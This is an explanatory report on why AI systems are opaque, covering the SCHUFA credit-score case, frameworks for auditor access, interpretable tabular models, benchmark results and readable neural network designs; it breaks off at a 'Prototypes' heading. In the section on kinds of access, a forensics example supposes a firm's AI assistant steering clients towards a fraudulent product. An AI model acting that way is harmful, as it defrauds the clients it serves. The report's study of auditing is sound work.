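# Is AI opacity necessary or chosen, and what does it do to auditing?

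## What opacity means and who can look inside

An AI system is opaque when people cannot tell how it arrived at its output. The term applies to systems as simple as a credit score that adds up a dozen numbers and as complex as a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which computes with billions of them. Philosophers of science took up opacity in the 2000s, when they were studying climate models and other large simulations. Courts and regulators had to deal with it once banks, hospitals and judges began to rely on software that learns from data. People who do not know the reasons for a decision have little basis for contesting it, and outside inspectors who cannot see how a system works have to rely more on what its owner tells them.

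In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ because of a score calculated by SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When she asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA told her that it was 85.96, as Verfassungsblog (2023) reports, and described its method only in general terms, according to the legal site datenrecht.ch. Citing trade secrets, it refused to disclose which data it had used or how it had weighted them. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gave its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

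Any of four things may keep an applicant like her from learning the reason for the decision. The model may be so complex that nobody can follow it, including the agency's own statisticians. Perhaps a simpler model would have worked, but nobody tried one. Perhaps nobody saved the data as they were on the day of the decision. Or the company may know the reason and refuse to disclose it.

In OQ's case the last cause is on record, and there is some evidence for the untried simpler model. SCHUFA's earlier method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. In March 2026 the agency introduced a score that adds up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, so people can work out their own score without statistical training. This doesn't show that the new score predicts missed payments as well as the old one, and lenders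 have been slow to switch. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 percent of companies had switched from its older industry scores, and about half of all customers were expected to do so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval first, so the slow uptake is weak evidence against the new score.

### Technical and deliberate opacity

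A system is technically opaque when people cannot follow how it works even with full access to it. It is deliberately opaque when its owner withholds information about it that the owner has or could easily produce. A court order can remove deliberate opacity but not technical opacity. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that the best way to achieve transparency depends on the source of the opacity.

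In the best-known account, from 2016, Jenna Burrell divided opacity into three kinds: secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical skill among the people looking, and the complexity of machine learning itself. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's explanation that the third kind stems from a mismatch between mathematical optimization over many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. Secrecy is deliberate opacity, and complexity is technical opacity. Lack of skill is neither, because some people can follow the system, and an expert who explains it to the others solves most of the problem.

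Publishing a simple scoring formula removes most of the opacity, but perhaps not all of it. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) has collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score from people whose rating fell although nothing in their finances had changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Anyone who can add can check the score, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the problem. A plausible explanation is that the published formula accounts for the new score but not the old one, so people can't see why their rating fell. People can also understand the calculation and still think the points are unfair.

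Burrell's division has no separate category for two of the applicant's four causes, the readable design that nobody tried and the record that nobody kept. Both are decisions that leave the owner honestly ignorant. A lender that picks an unreadable model can truthfully tell a regulator that it does not know why the model refused someone, and a lender that stored no records is not withholding any. Technical opacity can therefore be chosen. Whether opacity is technical or deliberate depends on what the owner could show today, but whether it is necessary or chosen also depends on what the owner could have built or kept earlier.

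### Why having the weights is not enough

A model here is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case and returns a number or a label, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its weights. To train a model, a program repeatedly runs past cases through it, compares each output with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

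The simplest models of this sort are easy to read. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It then converts the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the weight on late payments is positive, each additional late payment adds the same amount to z and so raises the estimated risk. The American scoring company FICO trains its credit models this way. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that FICO's technical report cites interpretability as a reason.

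A neural network computes layers of intermediate sums between its input and output. Each unit in a layer adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple rule, often passing the sum on if it is positive and passing on zero otherwise. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. They change from one applicant to the next, while the weights stay fixed.

A toy example shows how this makes a network harder to read. Suppose a network computes a risk score from two inputs, debt *d* and number of accounts *a*, in suitable units. One unit computes *d* − *a* and the other *a* − *d*, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the score is their sum. For an applicant with *d* = 3 and *a* = 1, the activations are 2 and 0, and the score is 2. For an applicant with *d* = 1 and *a* = 3, the activations are 0 and 2, and the score is also 2. Adding one unit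 of debt raises the first applicant's score to 3 but lowers the second's to 1. Even with all six weights visible, there is no single answer to how debt affects the score.

With six weights, a reader soon notices that the network measures the gap between the two inputs. Deep learning models have billions of parameters, according to Grote (2023) in *The Allure of Simplicity*, and nobody finds such patterns by eye among that many. Creel says that the information needed to produce the output is present, though not always as reasons that a person, however skilled, could understand. The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* stresses that training teaches such systems which inputs go with which labels but not why, so even a complete account of the arithmetic may contain nothing that a loan officer would recognise as a reason.

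### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Lipton's 2016 essay distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, both of which people had been calling "interpretability." Transparency concerns how the model works. In post-hoc explanation, a separate method accounts for the model's output after training, and the explanation may be useful even if it doesn't describe the mechanism.

He distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has its own meaning, as when a branch in a decision tree stands for patients with blood pressure above a certain value. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure; one can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but there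 is no such guarantee for deep networks. This report calls a model interpretable if its own form lets a person follow how inputs lead to the output, which covers the first two levels but not the third.

A model from a simple family can still be hard to interpret. Lipton argues that a very long list of rules, a deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A score that adds up twelve criteria easily passes the simulatability test but might fail it with 250, even if the arithmetic were equally plain. Single weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

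Some post-hoc explanations attribute a prediction to the model's inputs. In a hypothetical hospital case from Grote, a model predicts kidney failure, and a separate method attributes the prediction 25 percent to advanced age, 20 percent to high blood pressure, 15 percent to creatinine levels, and so on. Other explanations identify a small change to the inputs that would have altered the prediction. Post-hoc explanations let the developer keep the unreadable model without losing accuracy, but they may not match how the model works. Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which can be informative even though nobody can check them against the workings of the brain. He concedes that the division between explanation and mechanism is not absolute, since some methods applied after training try to establish what particular weights contribute.

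A standard that Lipton derives from European data protection rules may be more useful to someone in OQ's position. Under it, an explanation should make claims that could be shown to be false, and people should have some way to contest those claims and get the decision changed if they are false. A percentage breakdown that nobody can test would not meet this standard.

### The model and the single decision

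An applicant usually wants to know what happened in her own case, rather than how a model treats people in general. Creel separates these questions by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule the whole system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data used. Creel holds that having one kind does not guarantee having either of the others.

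The loan case supports her point. SCHUFA could publish its whole formula, and it might still be impossible for OQ to check her loan refusal if the agency had since overwritten the entries behind it. Conversely, a lender can keep a perfect record of a neural network's inputs and outputs without anybody being able to state the rule that connects them. The remedy for missing entries is a log, which is a stored record of what a system received, did and returned, with times and versions.

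Grote equates the contrast between functional and run opacity with the one machine learning researchers draw between "global" explanations of a model and "local" explanations of one prediction. This misses part of run transparency as Creel defines it, which includes knowing what the inputs were. A local explanation indicates which inputs mattered to an output but takes them as given, so it would not reveal that an entry in a credit file was wrong.

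### Four kinds of access

How much of this an outsider can find out depends on the access the owner gives them. These outsiders are often auditors. An audit is a systematic check of a system against a claim, a standard or a law, and it is external if someone other than the owner carries it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes third-party checks on the companies with the most capable models, sets out four kinds of access. The right-hand column below applies them to a lender's system.

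| Access | What the inspector gets | What it would allow in a loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Submit invented applicants and compare the results |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus partial views, such as output probabilities or the chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer) | See how close a refusal was to an approval |
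| White-box | Weights, architecture and all activations | Recompute any score and follow every intermediate number |
| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results, staff | Look up what the system received on the day, and ask why the developers chose this design |

Each of the first three kinds includes the one before it. An inspector may have outside-the-box access without access to the weights, or the reverse. This matters for OQ's question because the log of her application falls under outside-the-box access. With white-box access alone, an expert could reproduce the score of any applicant whose data the expert already had, but could not see what data the agency had held on OQ.

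The vocabulary is not settled. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access in their glossary but as outside-the-box in their table, and this report follows the table. Writers on forensics, the investigation of incidents after they happen, draw the lines differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines grey-box access as having the deployment logs, the prompts and the record of the system's actions, but not the weights or training data. A company that rents a model is usually in this position. The paper's running example is a financial advisory firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the model's provider has the weights, and an outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs. An investigator with grey-box access in this sense may have logs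 but no output probabilities, while an auditor with grey-box access in the other sense may have the reverse.

### When opacity is necessary

Opacity is necessary only if no readable design can do the job, no tool can read the design the developer used, and nobody could have kept or shown a useful record. If any of these conditions fails, the opacity is at least partly a choice. Cost, privacy or trade secrecy can justify that choice, but they don't make the opacity necessary.

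The common claim that accuracy requires opacity is a claim that the first condition holds. Whether the second holds can change with time, since a new method may make a previously unreadable network readable. People tend to forget the third, perhaps because it has nothing to do with understanding the model. A bank can store the inputs, version and output of a system it does not understand at all. SCHUFA's refusal to OQ fails the third condition because the agency had information about data and weights that it declined to give.

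*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that inscrutability always comes from decisions by the people who build and operate a system. Kroll reasons that whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, so they must have grounds for that judgement, and others can examine those grounds along with the design, inputs and outcomes. If an advertising company cannot say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, Kroll considers that a design choice. He calls it malpractice to deploy a system without adequate grounds.

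This is a strong argument about responsibility, and it refutes the excuse that nobody can control the machine. It is weaker as a reply to Burrell. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, and he does not want policy to demand an explanation of each behaviour. He asks instead for evidence that the system as a whole works as intended. Such evidence could satisfy a banking supervisor that a score predicts defaults, but OQ would still not know which entry in her file had counted against her.

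The disagreement comes from the phrase "does the job" in the first condition, which gives a developer the most room to argue. If a lender defines the job as predicting default as accurately as possible, it can reject a readable model for being even slightly less accurate. But an unreadable model may fail, however well it predicts, if the job includes giving refused applicants reasons they can check and contest.

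## Interpretable models for decisions from tables of data

Lenders, courts and hospitals keep much of what they know about people in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age, income or number of past arrests. These tables are a good place to test the claim that accuracy requires opacity, because a developer can train a readable model and an unreadable one on the same table and compare their errors on cases not used in training.

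A 2016 chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, shows the most accurate methods as the hardest to explain. Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who builds interpretable models, objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She argues that when the columns of a table have natural meanings, simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs a black box.

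### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin gives one that predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
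3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and no arrest for a 30-year-old with three prior offences. The young man's lawyer can read the list and see exactly what to object to.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program named CORELS derived it from data on people in Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

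share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses theorems that rule out most of them in advance. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scoring system adds up points instead. Rudin shows one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison:

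| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 percent, 0 means 26.9, 1 means 50.0, 2 means 73.1, 3 means 88.1 and 4 means 95.3. So a 22-year-old whose only prior arrest was under a local ordinance scores 2, for a risk of 73.1 percent. The model is a logistic regression with whole-number weights and a constant *b* of −1, so a score of 2 gives z = 1 and a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. According to Rudin, rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to produce inaccurate scores, so the program RiskSLIM searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10, with a penalty for each item it includes.

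In both of these models an input counts only through a few cut-off points. A generalized additive model replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to estimate a patient's risk of dying, with *b* = −3 and two inputs. The curve for age is 0 at 40 and 1.5 at 80. The curve for blood pressure is 1.5 at a dangerously low 90, falls to 0 at 120 and rises to 0.5 at 180. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 90 has z = −3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 0, a risk of 50 percent. With a pressure of 120, the same patient would have z = −1.5, a risk of 18 percent. A single weight could not produce the blood pressure curve, because it would make risk either rise or fall across the whole range. Doctors can check the whole model by looking at two charts.

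The version most often included in comparisons today is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It builds each curve from small decision trees and improves the curves one after another, as *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes.

An additive model with one curve per input cannot capture interactions between inputs, such as the gap between debt *d* and number of accounts *a* that the toy network measured. If a score is a curve for *d* plus a curve for *a*, then the scores at (3, 1) and (1, 3) must have the same total as the scores at (1, 1) and (3, 3), because both totals use the same four curve values. But the gaps total 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no choice of curves can reproduce the network. The developer can fix this by adding a joint term for *d* and *a*, which a reader can inspect as a coloured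 grid, though a model with dozens of these grids is no longer easy to read.

### Results on recidivism and credit

COMPAS is a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes in more than 130 factors, and defendants have challenged its secrecy. Rudin reports that the rule list above is just as accurate as COMPAS and has similar rates of false alarms and missed cases on the Broward County data.

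This comparison is evidence that courts gain no accuracy by tolerating COMPAS's secrecy, but it hardly tests whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS is not a complex machine learning model. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. The rule list also had an advantage, since CORELS derived it from data from the same county. Two studies that Rudin cites, one of them her own, provide better evidence. They found that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well across many definitions and types of crime.

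More inputs also create more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. Accuracy measured on a clean dataset doesn't reflect the effect of these errors.

Rudin's main example from credit is a 2018 competition in which FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. The organisers did not ask for an interpretable model because they did not expect that anyone could make one. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed no worse than black boxes on the FICO data, and an additive model that she and her colleagues entered won one of the prizes.

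She also argues that comparing models on a fixed dataset understates what readable models can do. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. The large gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the records and correcting them, and the most accurate final predictors were sparse.

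Other researchers have found interpretable models less accurate, as Johansson and co-authors did in 2011 when they compared methods on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) quotes Caruana and co-authors, who are known for a pneumonia model that had learned a dangerous rule, as writing that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility." Most of Rudin's examples come from her own projects, and she is unusually good at building interpretable models. She concedes that building them can take a lot of effort and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Those organisations may lose accuracy by choosing an interpretable model, even if an expert could have avoided the loss.

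### The set of good models

Both kinds of result make sense once one stops asking about "the" best model. Leo Breiman, a statistician, noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set collects all the models that are nearly as good as the best:

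{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept.

Suppose a lender tries five models on 10,000 past loans.

| Model | Wrong predictions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,800 | 18.0% |
| Neural network | 1,820 | 18.2% |
| Additive model | 1,860 | 18.6% |
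| Scoring system | 1,890 | 18.9% |
| Rule list | 1,960 | 19.6% |

The lowest error is 0.180. With ε = 0.01 the cut-off is 0.190, so the set contains every model except the rule list, and the lender can pick the additive model or the scoring system. With ε = 0.005 the cut-off is 0.185, and only the two unreadable models remain. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) makes the general point that accuracy and interpretability conflict when no interpretable model is in the set of accurate ones. Assuming in advance that they conflict would be a mistake.

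The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. It should at least be no smaller than the difference in error rates that the data can reliably detect. With 10,000 loans, an error rate near 18 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same loans can be somewhat more precise, but a lender that insists on ε = 0.005 may still reject the additive model by chance.

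The choice of F also matters, because a developer who never tried an additive model has left it out of F and will honestly report that the set contains no readable models.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Real model classes contain too many models to list, so researchers have looked for signs that the set of accurate models is large. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a practical check. If several very different algorithms perform similarly on the data, the set is probably large.

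In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise in the outcomes makes the set of almost equally accurate models large. For example, whether a borrower defaults depends partly on illness, divorce and job loss, which the table doesn't record.

Noise in the outcomes makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong on 10 percent of cases, its error on a single case is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, with a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If noise then flips 20 percent of the outcomes at random, the model is wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent of cases, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.

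*Variable errors make training less reliable.* The difference between a model's error on the training cases and its error on new ones has an upper bound that grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest error variance of any good model and n is the number of cases. More noise therefore makes it easier for a complex model to learn chance patterns in the sample.

*Analysts respond by simplifying.* A competent analyst tests the model on cases left out of training and, when it does worse on them, moves to a simpler class of model. After Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the decision trees that did best on this kind of check were shallower.

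*A larger fraction of models are good in simpler model classes.* As decision trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. Across 19 datasets, the fraction of models in the Rashomon set (the models that perform nearly as well as the best one) fell as the class became more complex.

In a separate experiment, the researchers flipped up to 25 percent of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good decision trees of depth four. On average, the number rose as this noise increased. The COMPAS and FICO datasets, which are noisy to begin with, had more good trees than cleaner datasets.

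The argument depends most on its third step. Even if a large *fraction* of simple models are good, the best of them may not match the best complex model, so this has to be checked on left-out cases. A tree of depth six is also simpler than one of depth ten but not necessarily easy to read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets of good models rests mostly on experiments and that they have no tight theoretical bounds. Noise is also not the only factor that matters. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little noise on which almost any method does well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise. Still, data on loans, crime and illness are noisy, so the argument applies in these areas, where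 the stakes for individuals are high.

### When readability costs accuracy and when it helps

Semenova's bound contains n as well as noise, and this suggests when the argument should fail. With enough data, a complex model can tell patterns from accidents even if the outcomes are noisy. Dziugaite and colleagues work this out without having to define interpretability. They assume only that somebody has marked certain models in a class as interpretable, without looking at the training data, and that the developer must choose among those. The error of whatever model results has two parts:

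error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error because the developer has only a sample and may not find that model. Removing models from a class can never lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error because it leaves fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Whether the total error rises or falls depends on the case. In the invented example below, only the amount of data changes.

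| Data | Any model allowed | Interpretable models only | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10 + 6 = 16% | 12 + 2 = 14% | Helps by 2 points |
| Moderate | 10 + 3 = 13% | 12 + 1 = 13% | None |
| Plenty | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5% | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2% | Costs 1.7 points |

People who generalise from different rows will contradict each other, which is roughly what happened in the literature. On this analysis, a national lender with millions of records is more likely than a small clinic to lose accuracy by using an interpretable model.

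There may also be a good interpretable model that nobody can find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C," where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Assuming a standard conjecture about computation, no efficient program can learn such rules in this short form. The task becomes feasible if the program may write the rule as a much longer formula. The short and long versions make identical predictions, so requiring a readable rule here increases computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. CORELS and RiskSLIM are attempts to do this harder computation on problems of practical size.

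### The gap in 2026

When Rudin wrote, the strongest general method for tables was usually gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken them. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, most of them artificial. A lender feeds in its past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training.

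*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that ranks methods for tables by Elo rating, the system used in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91 percent of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratings as of the end of October 2026. Classification means predicting a category, such as default or no default, and regression means predicting a quantity.

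| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best foundation model | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

The last three rows are for averages of several tuned versions. A single tuned EBM, the easiest version for a person to read, has an overall rating of 1,220.

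Credit, recidivism and diagnosis are mostly classification problems, where the EBM, an additive model, is not far behind boosted trees. A gap of 114 points means that LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 66 percent of classification datasets. In regression, LightGBM should win on 89 percent. But the best foundation model should beat the EBM on about 97 percent of classification datasets.

Elo ratings reflect how often a method beats others, but not by how much. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error, averaged over datasets. In Cheng and colleagues' table, it is 20.6 percent for the EBM, 17.1 percent for LightGBM and 4.4 percent for the top foundation model. In *TabArena*'s original table of June 2025, it was 14.4 percent for the EBM and 8.3 percent for LightGBM. Both have therefore fallen further behind the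 best methods, and the gap has grown more for boosted trees than for additive models.

The absolute gains of foundation models over boosted trees are moderate. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that one such model, TabPFN, leads boosted trees by an average of 0.026 on 49 classification datasets (0.854 against 0.828).

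The same pattern holds for loans. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of borrowers, some of whom had defaulted (*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, 2026). They measured how well each method separated defaulters from other borrowers using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. TabPFN-3, a later version of TabPFN, had a higher average AUROC than a leading boosted-tree method on 13 of the 14 datasets. Its gains were largest where data were scarce or defaults were rare.

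That last finding is awkward for defenders of simple models. In Dziugaite's analysis, restricting the class of models is most likely to help when data is scarce, because that is when complex models have the most estimation error. But a foundation model has already learned patterns from other tables, so its estimation error may be much smaller. The old statistical argument for simplicity still holds against a neural network trained from scratch on a small table, but it is weaker against a foundation model.

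Suppose the lender from the earlier example adds a foundation model with an error of 16.5 percent. With ε = 0.01, the cut-off drops to 17.5 percent, and every other model, including boosted trees, falls out of the Rashomon set. At this margin, the lender now faces a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But it should be careful about calling the foundation model necessary, because if it was content with an error of 18 percent last year, it has already shown that it can do business with a less accurate model. Banks have long accepted lower accuracy. Baesens and colleagues remark that linear models are the only approach that might be called the industry standard, although boosted trees have done better in benchmarks for years.

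Foundation models are also less readable than boosted trees. A foundation model produces no fitted formula for the lender's own customers, and its prediction for one applicant depends on the whole table of past borrowers the lender supplied. Some researchers are trying to transfer part of the accuracy gain to readable models. The 2026 paper on feature interactions uses foundation models to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should treat jointly. It's too early to tell how much of the gap this can close.

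### Whether proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that if making a medical model interpretable reduces its accuracy, the loss usually isn't worth it. As Fazelpour summarises him, London holds that accurate and reliable decisions matter more to patients than understanding how the model reached them, and that hospitals can pursue many of the aims of interpretability by other means. For example, they can test a model's safety on data from many different populations. Medical practice gives this some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain, and few patients would have wanted them to withhold it until then.

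Fazelpour replies that London compares models, whereas patients depend on the decisions doctors make with them. A doctor who understands roughly when a model goes wrong can overrule it then and add information it lacks, such as something the patient said. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand better may therefore lead to more accurate decisions. Likewise, an updated model can be better on average but worse on the cases where doctors had learned to rely on the old version.

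According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine the score with that seriousness themselves. A judge who does not know this may assume the score already includes it.

Fazelpour makes a good case that such gains can occur, citing experiments on teams of people and machines, but this is not evidence that they occur in most hospitals or outweigh a given loss in accuracy. His other objection seems to me harder for London to answer. Accuracy tests only show how well a model predicts the outcome its developer measured. One American health system predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, which disadvantaged Black patients because less had been spent on their care for the same needs. Testing such a model's accuracy in more hospitals would only confirm that it predicts costs very well.

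People do not automatically understand readable models, either. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) found no simple relation between the type of model and what its users understood. Fazelpour mentions a study in which people lost trust in predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree. Such results are evidence against calling a model interpretable because of its form alone. They matter less to OQ, who could ask a debt adviser to explain a scoring system.

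Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stricter rule would do little to restrict foundation models that are more accurate. The weaker rule would require the lender in the example to disclose that its additive model makes 210 more mistakes per 10,000 loans than its foundation model. A supervisor could then decide whether to accept those extra mistakes in exchange for reasons that refused applicants can check.

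## Neural networks built to be readable

Credit files and court records have columns that mean something on their own. In a photograph, one pixel's brightness is little help in telling whether the picture shows a cat, because the cat may be anywhere in the frame. Similarly, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. No short list of rules works on images or text, so developers use neural networks. Whether these networks have to be opaque depends on whether anyone can build one whose intermediate quantities a person can read.

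### More concepts than neurons

Reading a network would be tedious but possible if each of its units, or neurons, stood for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some neurons do match a concept cleanly, but that this seems rare in large language models. It attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions (roughly, neurons in a layer). The researchers trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions, and the networks stored all five when each feature was rarely present.

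They can do this by giving each concept a direction rather than its own neuron. In the example below, five concepts are spaced evenly around a circle, and each row shows the activations one concept produces when it appears alone.

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| French | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Dates | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Computer code | −0.81 | −0.59 |
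| Grief | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 is positive for three unrelated concepts: baseball, French and grief. A later layer can still tell them apart. To test for a concept, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's row and adds the two products. For a text about baseball, this gives 1.00 for baseball, 0.31 each for French and grief, and −0.81 for each of the other two concepts. If the layer drops every result below 0.5, only baseball is left.

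The scheme can fail when two concepts appear together. Baseball and dates together produce activations of 0.19 and 0.59. The test then gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for French, so the network misses both and detects French, which is absent. If each concept appears independently in 1 percent of texts, two or more coincide in only about one text in a thousand, compared with 81 percent of texts if each appears in half of them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and says that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

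Superposition explains why an expert with every weight may still be unable to read a network, because the expert has to find the directions that represent concepts and nothing in the network labels them. It doesn't show that the network had to be unreadable, since five neurons could have stored the five concepts without overlap. Superposition lets a network store more concepts in the same number of neurons, so a readable network would probably need more neurons or store fewer concepts.

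### Concept bottlenecks

The most direct way to make a neural network readable is to decide in advance what some of its neurons stand for. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and co-authors introduced in 2020, one part of the network computes a value for each concept on a list, and a second part computes the answer from those values alone. In the original version, the second part is a weighted sum.

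Suppose such a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The first part gives 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for a narrowed joint, and the second computes severity as

1 × spurs + 2 × narrowing = 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3

A radiologist who sees that the joint is narrowed can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the severity grade to 2.9. With an ordinary network, the radiologist could overrule the grade but not correct the observation behind it.

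This design requires extra labelling, because somebody has to mark the concepts in the training images as well as the right answers. The loss of accuracy can be small. In Koh's tests on knee X-rays and bird photographs, the models came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, and they improved further when people corrected the concepts. But the result depends on the list of concepts, because the second part of the model never receives anything the list omits. Some later designs loosen the bottleneck to recover accuracy. Others add unlabelled concepts for the network to define during training, which leaves values in the middle of the network that nobody has named.

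A subtler problem is leakage, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had to deal with in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. If training rewards only correct answers, the concept values can come to carry extra information. A bone-spur value of 0.90 might mean "spurs, older scanner" and 0.92 "spurs, newer scanner." The model would look readable, but part of its reasoning would depend on information hidden in the second decimal place. One remedy is to train the second part of the model on the true concept labels instead of the first part's estimates, so that it never learns to use such signals.

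Even without leakage, only the last step is readable. The radiologist can see that the narrowing value was 0.2 but not why the network computed 0.2 from the pixels. This matters less in radiology, where an expert can check the value by looking at the joint, than it would for a concept that is hard to check, such as "likely to reoffend."

### Prototypes

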